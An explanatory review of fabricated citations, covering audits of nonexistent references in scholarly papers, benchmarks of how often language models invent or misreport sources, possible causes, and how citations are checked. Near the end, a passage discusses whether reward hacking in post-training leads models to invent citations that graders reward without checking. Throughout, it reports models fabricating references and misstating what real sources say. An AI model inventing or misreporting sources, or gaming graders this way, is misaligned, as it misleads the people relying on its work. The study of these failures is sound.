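Nobody kept a list of invented court cases before 2023, but researchers can still check the reference lists of old scholarly papers. They have found that scholars cited nonexistent papers before ChatGPT, though rarely and mostly by accident. Such references have become much more common since 2024, but the rate is uncertain because the two largest audits give figures that differ almost twentyfold.

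### Phantom references before ChatGPT

The best-known nonexistent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, began as an example of reference format in the publisher Elsevier's guidelines for authors. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed the reference and told Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies citations. Harzing reported in *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) that authors had cited it nearly 400 times. By 2019 the count was over 500, according to *18 pages tagged "academic referencing"*, an index of her blog.

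Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that nearly 90% of the citations to the phantom reference were in conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those were in Elsevier's Procedia series. Harzing suspects that some authors wrote their papers in a template and forgot to replace the sample reference, or didn't realise they had to. Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) also mentions a possible bug in referencing or proofing software. These authors were careless, but they probably weren't making up evidence.

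Garbled entries spread in a similar way. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found 16 papers from leading AI conferences that cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The wrong title may come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, which many AI conferences use for peer review. Many authors would probably miss the error, since 41.5% of the 94 researchers in the same team's survey admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

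Paper mills are a less innocent source of nonexistent references. They had reason to pad reference lists long before ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have counted how many references they invented. The available examples are recent. CIDRAP describes 11 papers from 2025, all in one surgical journal and with the same two core authors, that contained 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. A mill could have used AI for these, so they don't show how often mills invented references in earlier years.

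Xu and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common nonexistent references were before AI. They used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer-security conferences, and 16 people then spent about a month checking the 2,530 it flagged. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference. Most affected papers had only one, and the average paper had 39 references, so roughly one reference in 4,000 was invalid.

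The rate of outright invention must have been lower, because this count includes garbled titles and papers that may exist but that nobody outside an institution can see. Xu and colleagues suspect that one untraceable paper is an internal document, which appears in Google Scholar only because the same group of researchers keeps citing it.

### How Zhao and colleagues estimated the rise

The largest audit covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dated January 2020 to August 2025. Zhao and colleagues took them from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central. The matching rules are in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. After setting aside the 18% of references that had no title, they worked in four steps:

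1. *Matching.* They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research. They accepted a match if the titles differed by no more than three characters, if one title began or ended with the other, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of the two titles' combined length. This left 4.9% of references unmatched.
2. *Cleaning.* They used the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini to remove references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then re-read references whose titles the software had extracted wrongly. A second search brought the share down to 1.54%.
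3. *Google Scholar.* They looked up the remaining references there. A reference counted as real if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if at least three works had cited the title.
4. *Subtracting the baseline.* They measured how far the unmatched rate had risen since November 2022, the month in which ChatGPT came out.

The three-citation rule exists because Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a nonexistent paper from the article that cites it. Without a threshold, that entry could make a fabricated reference count as real. But the rule still counts a nonexistent paper as real if it has been cited widely enough, so the Van der Geer article, with its hundreds of citations, would pass.

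For the last step they fitted the regression

*U* = *α* + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ᵥ + error,

where *U* is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. The term *γ*ᵥ allows for the fact that references to some journals are always harder to match than others. What remains, *ε*ₜ, is the change in the probability of being unmatched between November 2022 and month *t*. Suppose that 0.10% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.37% in August 2025, with the same mix of cited journals. The excess would be 0.27%, and Zhao and colleagues would treat that excess as fabricated.

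| Collection | Contents | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data stop in August, so part of this total is projected from an exponential curve. The total may count some references twice, since a biology paper can be on bioRxiv as a preprint and in PubMed Central as an article, but it leaves out most of the world's journals.

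An excess of unmatched references can have causes other than fabrication. Papers from 2025, for example, cite other 2025 papers that an index may not yet include. To check for such problems, eight students searched by hand, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the share that didn't exist agreed with the regression's estimate to within the margin of error. With a sample of 100, that margin is about ten percentage points either way, so the test was rough, but it would have exposed a large mistake.

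The PubMed Central figure may well be too low. Many of the unmatched references were to real articles in little-known non-English journals, so Zhao and colleagues excluded references to any journal cited fewer than ten times in their sample before 2023. This filter would also have removed references to invented journals.

### Which papers contain fabricated references

Fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points there.

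The rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for authors working alone or in small teams. Inexperience seems to matter too. Zhao and colleagues matched each affected paper with an unaffected one from the same month and field and compared their last authors, who in many fields are the senior researchers. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Someone new to a field has read less of its literature, so is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar.

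By 2025, however, researchers who cited nonexistent papers were publishing about as much as everyone else. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs have let inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. If so, the people most likely to cite nonexistent work have also increased their output the most.

A journal's impact is a poor guide to whether its references exist, except at the extremes. The lowest-impact tenth of journals had clearly higher rates of nonexistent references, and the highest-impact tenth had clearly lower rates. Among the rest, rates varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

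The invented references also credit real people. When a name in an invented reference matched a researcher working on a related subject, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable genuine references.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found so many fewer

Topaz and colleagues searched the same archive of biomedical papers and found far fewer fabrications. In their *Lancet* letter, excerpted by beSpacific, they report 4,046 fabricated references out of 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch puts the number of fabricated references at 4,406, presumably by mistake. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

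To compare this with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%, it has to be a share of references. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026 and checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate is

0.00569 / 39 ≈ 0.015%.

That is about a nineteenth of Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central. The real gap is probably wider, because the lower rate is from early 2026, and fabrications had been increasing since August 2025.

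The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PMID, the number that PubMed assigns to each paper in its database. This left out 23% of references, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index. But a nonexistent paper has no PMID either, so a fabricated reference could get into their audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it.

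The references that Topaz and colleagues did not check could be enough to explain the gap. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 10,000 references would include 27 fabrications. Topaz and colleagues would check about 7,700 of them and, at their own rate, find one. Both teams would be right if the other 2,300 references contained about 26 fabrications, or 1.1%. That rate is plausible, because nonexistent papers would naturally end up among the unchecked references.

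The rest of their procedure was also cautious. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number and flagged mismatches. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, then removed references that looked like informal versions of real titles, such as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which refers to a real paper with a much longer title. This step might also have cleared fabricated titles that resembled real ones. Finally, the team counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of four databases, one of which was Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates some entries from citations in other papers, so unless the team ignored those entries, some fabrications would have passed as real.

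Three reviewers checked 500 results and found that 91% of the references the team called fabricated really were. The team did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' rate is probably much closer to the truth.

A separate hand check also suggests that the *Lancet* figure is too low. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s journalists and the company Grounded AI sampled about 4,000 publications from 2025, across all subjects and five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists looked up the references in the worst 100 and confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. This is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times Topaz and colleagues' rate for that year, and the journalists didn't check a few hundred other publications with some risk. If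 the rate holds everywhere, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 have at least one such reference.

Topaz and colleagues' audit is more useful for the trend and for a human baseline. Papers from 2023, most of which were written too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect, contained about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 100,000 references. Some of those were probably false alarms. If the 9% of results that were wrong were spread evenly over all the papers, they would account for about 1.5 of the four, and the true increase since 2023 would be more than twentyfold instead of the reported twelvefold or so.

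### Audits that people checked by hand

Automated counts can go badly wrong in the other direction. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 survey papers about AI through a checking program and reported that 17% led nowhere. By İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of these failures were real papers whose references the software had mangled while extracting them from PDFs. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, had no plausible match. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

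Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, also began with software but confirmed every case themselves. They searched all 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025 for references to conference papers or arXiv preprints that matched nothing in four databases. The software flagged 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked each paper's flagged references until they found a fabricated one or had checked them all. They confirmed that 295 papers had at least one, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms.

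Of the 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%.

Denny and colleagues checked 113,588 references in computing-education papers published since 2021. They verified 30 as fabricated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At one annual conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Their software couldn't match 73,968 of the references, and they followed up only the 904 of these that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed many earlier fabrications. But they used the same rule for every year, so the rule can't explain why they found none before 2025.

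| Audit | Papers | Share with a nonexistent reference, earlier | Share, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education | None found (2021–2024) | 2.3% (SIGCSE symposium, 2026) |
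| Naddaf and Quill | All fields, five publishers | Not measured | 1.6% (2025) |

These rates depend on definitions as well as on fields. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, while Denny and colleagues also counted real titles with invented authors. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts substantially wrong author lists, and reports at least *two* likely fabrications in about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers. An earlier scan of that year's papers by GPTZero found fabrications in only 53 of 4,841, or 1.1%. Russinovich and colleagues relied on software to decide what was fabricated, so some of their cases may be false alarms, but GPTZero's published list stops at 100 examples, so it will miss some.

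### How much of the rise comes from AI

None of these researchers saw how a reference got into a paper. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of the fabrications they found. Zhao and colleagues call the whole excess since November 2022 "hallucinated", but they assumed this rather than measured it.

In biomedicine, the 2023 rate would have produced about a tenth of the affected papers found in early 2026, so the other nine tenths are an increase over that rate. At the conferences Xu and colleagues studied, only about 45% of the affected papers in 2025 are an increase over the earlier rate. Their count includes more of the garbled titles and untraceable documents that people were already citing before ChatGPT.

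Timing is part of the case for blaming AI for the new ones. In all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and has since risen sharply, with the steepest growth starting in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publishing, since journals take 100 to 200 days to print a submission. That can't be the main reason, because the steepest growth also starts in mid-2024 on arXiv, where preprints appear without journal delays. Zhao and colleagues think the cause may be newer AI tools that search for sources and write the citations themselves. Xu and colleagues have a similar explanation for the jump in 2025, but neither team tested it.

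Fields that use LLMs more also have more fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimated LLM use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that it correlated with fabricated references across subfields at 0.44, or 0.36 with a different detection method. Individual papers show the same pattern. This is good evidence, but not proof, that LLM use causes the fabrications, since authors who are careless about references may also be more likely to have an AI system write their abstracts.

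The form of the errors is harder to explain without AI. More than half of Denny and colleagues' cases were hybrids, with a real title and some invented authors. Neither a typing error nor a forgotten template would produce those, but models readily do when asked for references. Nick Morley of Grounded AI, which sells software to detect citation problems, told Naddaf and Quill that the problems his company saw in 2025 were different from those it had found before LLMs became widespread.

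According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues also mention more activity by paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. Changes in the archive can't explain the rise on arXiv or at the computing conferences. Paper mills may account for some of the worst papers, but most of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like ordinary authors failing to check. Mills that invent references in 2026 are also probably using LLMs to do it.

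An author who never used AI can still cite a paper that AI made up. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", which does not exist but has been cited by at least two papers. Anyone could have copied the reference from there by hand. Sakai and colleagues therefore warn against treating a nonexistent reference as proof that an author used AI, and they oppose automatic penalties.

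It's reasonable to attribute most of the rise to AI, directly or through copying, but no one can yet put a percentage on it. Researchers could start by asking the people who wrote the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit where their references came from, even if some wouldn't admit to using AI.

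## How often AI systems invent or misreport sources

Language models often make up papers when they cite scholarly work from memory. In the raw output of tested models released in the first five months of 2026, about a third of references cited from memory were to papers that don't exist. Search tools prevent most of these inventions, but models that search still misreport real sources. In one deliberately hard test, about 30% of the claims in the raw output of the best search-enabled models failed a check against their cited sources.

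### References from memory

Walters and Wilder made one of the early measurements in 2023, using the models then behind ChatGPT without web search. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports that they found GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The decline has not continued at that pace, or the problem would be almost gone by now.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the roughly 332,000 references the models produced, 50.3% matched no paper. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and confirmed that 392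 were invented.

After leading the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, Maxim Topaz tested newer models with Zhang and other colleagues. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), they removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Across tests in April and July 2026, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that doesn't exist. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

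Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were invented. Among models that nearly always answered, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0%. The passages may have been harder than usual, because 50 of the 69 contained a fabricated reference when published, and some of those may have no real paper that fits.

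Models have done better with American case law. The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues tested eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025. The researchers' description doesn't mention web search, so the models were probably citing from memory. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' case citations were to nonexistent cases or had mismatched names. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

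Liu and colleagues based the prompts on real filings that contained AI-invented cases. This makes the test realistic, but may also have skewed it towards topics on which models do badly.

### Invention when models can search

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten AI systems that search the web, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

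Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but they could also be too high. A real page that has gone offline counts as invented if the archive never saved it. A wrong address for a real article also counts as an invented link, even though the source exists.

They also report that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than ordinary search-enabled models do, 10.7% against 4.8%. The higher figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the pooled links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

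Search doesn't guarantee an accurate reference even when the user names the paper. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers, with search switched on. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Some of the faulty references had a single wrong number, while others had the wrong title, authors and venue, as if the model had described a different paper.

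The mistakes must cluster in the same references, because if they were scattered at random across about eight fields per reference, only 24% of the references would be fully correct (0.836⁸).

Models rarely invent references when they only have to choose from a list. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested 11 models by showing them a set of papers and asking them to cite about ten. No model cited something outside the set more than 1.2% of the time. The rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5, which had invented half of its references in Xu and colleagues' test.

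### The newest models and Thai statutes

The strongest models of late 2026 hardly ever invent a section of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked whether each section they cited exists. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Some small open-weight models invented far more, up to 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

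Statutes are an easier test than journal articles because a country has a limited number of laws. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,400 sections, so a guessed section number will often exist, but it may still be the wrong one. Without search, no model's citations matched the court's with an F1 score above 0.60, although some of the other sections the models cited may also have been relevant.

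These models may not be equally reliable with scholarly references. The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026.

| Test | Systems | Search | What counts as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025 | Off and on | No paper with a similar title | 14% to 95% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, run in April and July 2026 | No | No paper with a similar title | 10% to 98% |
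| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT defaults, late 2023 to late 2025 | Not mentioned | No such case, or a mismatched name | About 25%, then 1.23%, then 6.57% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Dead link with no archived copy | 3% to 13% |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 33 models, late 2026 | No | No such law or section | 0% to 53% |

### Why the rates differ so much

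Model size explains part of the range. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer that supplied models in several sizes, the smallest model named real papers least often. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of responses, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%. The models in the table that invented papers most often are small ones that few people would choose for a literature search.

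Models invent references more often on obscure and recent topics. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate was 29% for research on language processing and 80% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek, the best model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category. The rate also rose with the date on the reference, from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. A model has no data on papers published after its training data ended, but it can still generate fake references with recent dates.

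The obscurity of a source doesn't fully explain error rates. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations, yet had the highest error rate. The GPT-4o models cited much less famous cases and made the fewest errors.

The wording of the request also matters. Xu and colleagues' prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that followed the instructions had to keep producing references even after it ran out of real ones. The number requested seems to matter less, since asking for 30 references instead of 10 had no consistent effect. The prompt also included example papers, and Grok 4 Fast invented all its references on artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of those examples.

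Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search. The average rate was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%. They controlled search through a third-party service and turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so it isn't clear how much searching the models did.

Models with a search tool don't always use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a study by Kale in which four models used search on only 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. In the Thai test, the proprietary models invented almost nothing when they had a search tool. Several small models had the tool but rarely or never used it, and they invented up to 24% of the sections they cited.

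Finally, there is the matching rule. Xu and colleagues compared only titles and accepted a reference if a real title was at least 90% similar. Topaz and colleagues used a similar rule, but also recorded whether the authors were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, but the author list was correct in only 28.7% of those. Usually the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. Under a definition like Denny and colleagues', which counts real titles with invented authors as fabricated, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate could be as high as

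13.0% + 76.6% × (1 − 0.287) ≈ 68%.

The same responses can therefore give a rate of 13% or nearly 70%. (The higher figure treats every incorrect author list as an invented one, so it is an upper limit for this group.)

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A reference can pass all of these tests and still contain a quotation error. Older legal studies found that models often misreported real cases. Demir reports a hallucination rate of at least 58% for the general-purpose models in Dahl and colleagues' 2024 study.

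That was probably an underestimate for the questions about holdings. Dahl and colleagues had labelled those answers by asking each question twice and checking whether the answers agreed, but a model can give the same wrong answer both times. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct, even though they had deliberately favoured answers that Dahl's team had not labelled as hallucinations.

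Legal tools that search a database before answering did better. Magesh and colleagues tested several commercial ones in 2024, including some that companies had advertised as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, which is a share of questions rather than citations.

The best recent measurement is *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which uses 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims, and a second model generated follow-up questions. For everything but programming, an AI judge broke the answers into separate claims, fetched the full text of the sources where it could, and checked whether each claim's reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim failed if it failed either check.

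Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60% of claims without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with search also failed on about 30%. These rates include both bad references and real sources that don't support the claim, but Fan and colleagues found that the second kind of failure remained common with search on. In their example, a model cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and describes the questions as time-sensitive, although the paper says the answers should not change over time.

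Fan and colleagues made the test hard on purpose, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that three in ten claims in an ordinary chatbot answer are wrong. Half of their research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and errors built up as conversations went on. The judge was also imperfect. In a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If the judge disagreed with reviewers equally often in the other subjects, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate between about 18%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 42%, if every disagreement was a missed error.

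A citation can also fail to support a claim that is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traces claims in chatbot answers to the pages the chatbots had found. The cited pages supported many of the claims, but a "non-trivial fraction" were supported only by pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, these claims were nearly as accurate as the properly cited ones. A strict checker would still mark them as quotation errors, because a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the evidence. Claims that no retrieved page supported, which probably came from the model's memory, were less accurate.

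Even when a citation supports a claim, the model may have written the claim from memory and then attached a page that seemed to fit. *Retrieved but Not Read* cites an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind. They used a single open model and deliberately altered the documents, so the figure may not apply to commercial products. Scholars do something similar when they add a reference to a finished sentence without rereading the source.

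In law, a model can report a real provision accurately and still get the answer wrong because it has the wrong version. *NitiBench+* includes a 2014 case in which a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age benefit from Thailand's social security fund. The court refused because the law then in force did not include siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. When a model read today's text, it cited the correct section but said the woman should get the money.

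Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that reading the current text of an amended section lowered the scores of 13 open-weight models by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. When the section had since been repealed, the loss was 0.79 points. The averages are small partly because many amendments change only the wording. Even when given the sections the court had relied on, in the versions then in force, the proprietary models in the main test reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers.

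### What leads models to invent and misreport

A model without search rebuilds a reference from patterns in its training data, and it reproduces details most accurately when the data repeated them many times. This fits the errors Topaz and colleagues found. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the full author list was right only 52% of the time. A paper's later authors appear in fewer places than its journal or first author, since many citations shorten the list to "et al."

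Real references also come back more consistently. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and measured how often each model gave the same titles, using

stability = 1 − (different titles) / (all titles).

The average was as high as 0.58 for real papers, but no model averaged more than 0.23 for invented ones. A model that has learned a famous paper tends to produce it every time, whereas an invented title is usually new. Topaz and colleagues likewise found that models hardly ever repeated the fabricated references that originally appeared in their test passages.

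None of this explains why models don't simply say that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and score models, in an argument that Demir and Naboulsi both summarise. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining, however unlikely the guess is. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, a guess earns

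*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of four points, a model should cite a source only if it is more than 80% sure. A lawyer facing a fine for a false citation might want a much larger penalty, but ordinary accuracy scores set *c* at zero.

In Demir's October 2026 experiment, some models rarely abstained when every option was wrong. Each of 5,314 items gave a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed. The models had to pick the missing holding from five candidates or answer that none was right. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini the highest, while GPT-6 Luna picked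 a holding in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%.

Most of the six text-generating models were small and cheap, and those with a reasoning setting used the lowest one above none, so larger models might do better. A more cautious model can also reject correct answers. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of the items that had no correct one, but it answered "none" for 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. None of the six text-generating models did so for more than 8%.

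Naboulsi's November 2026 study tested whether training makes models more likely to invent references. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Naboulsi compared 12 versions of three open-weight models, taken before, during and after post-training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods in advance.

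Asking the post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it to 45%, so length was not the main reason for the increase. The 74% includes a correction that Naboulsi made to the checking procedure. Under the procedure as registered, the share rose from 32% to 57%.

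The rate for base models instead fell from 9% to 1%, but they seldom cited anything. When Naboulsi added a fourth base model, its rate rose from 48% to 72%, so asking for sources doesn't always lower a base model's rate.

One explanation is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well on a measure while getting worse at what it is meant to measure. If graders prefer answers with more citations and don't check them, training could encourage models to invent citations. Naboulsi built a simple model that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, mostly because the post-trained model's answer had more citations.

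Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward hacking caused the increase in invented sources is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi expected reward hacking to increase invention most on questions with real but obscure sources, and it didn't. The models may instead have been following the instruction to provide citations. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn to imitate sample answers. That fits reward hacking poorly, because the stages that reward preferred answers come later.

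The prompt can also make models cite less often. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

Developers may be able to make models hold back more selectively. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one eight-billion-parameter model as it wrote references. Given one invented and one real reference from questions not used in training, the classifier picked out the invented one 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Developers might be able to use the signal to make a model decline or search instead, though the result doesn't show that the model knows when it is inventing a reference.

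## How people and software check citations

Checking whether a cited paper or case exists usually takes a minute or two. Checking whether it supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it, and may require expertise. Before publication, people check existence unevenly and check support even less. Software is now good at checking existence and is improving at checking support, but when errors are rare, most of its warnings are false alarms.

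### Checks on scholarly papers

Authors are in the best position to check a citation, because they chose the source and know what they want it to support. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, mostly in AI and computer security, about how they check citations. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 65 (87%) said they always look up a reference that an AI system gives them, even when it looks perfect. But 39 of all 94 respondents (41%) had at some point pasted in a reference entry from the internet without checking it.

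Xu and colleagues suspect that some respondents overstated how careful they are, which is plausible. But the two answers conflict less than they seem to, because one question was about references from AI systems and the other was about entries from any website. Also, only 13 people said they often pasted entries unchecked. A researcher can distrust ChatGPT and still trust Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which was the main source of reference details for 61 of the 84 people who answered that question.

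Fewer authors say they always check that a cited paper contains the claim. Of 84 respondents, 48 said they always do, 20 said they do most of the time, and 14 said they do only for critical claims. Thirty-eight said they would cite a paper based on its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text. Two of the AI users said that when an AI system gives them a reference with a broken link, they keep the reference and delete the link.

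Peer reviewers look at reference lists mainly to see what is missing. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 7 check the list carefully, 18 skim it and 5 don't look. When asked what they look for, 28 chose missing related work and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. A reviewer who knows the field may notice that an author has misreported a famous paper, but is unlikely to open an unfamiliar one.

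Of the 30 reviewers, 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. That isn't strong evidence of carelessness, because if 1% of submissions had a fake reference, a reviewer who had read 20 would have an 18% chance of having seen at least one.

Copy editors usually work on a paper after a journal has accepted it. They can catch a name spelled two ways, a missing year or a citation with no entry in the reference list. They may also notice a fabricated reference if they try to link it to a database record and find nothing. They don't normally read the sources, so they will miss most quotation errors. Several publishers told *Nature* that they were exploring or building software to screen references in submissions.

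The student editors of American law reviews do much more checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *At Least One Cheer for Law Reviews*, a blog post by a law professor, describes them as meticulous about checking that sources support the author's claims and that quotations are accurate. In principle this catches every kind of citation error, but it doesn't catch bad sources. The post gives the example of a Holocaust denier who cites books by other deniers. It reports no error rates, so it's unclear how much this work improves accuracy. Few science journals could copy the system without a similar supply of student labour.

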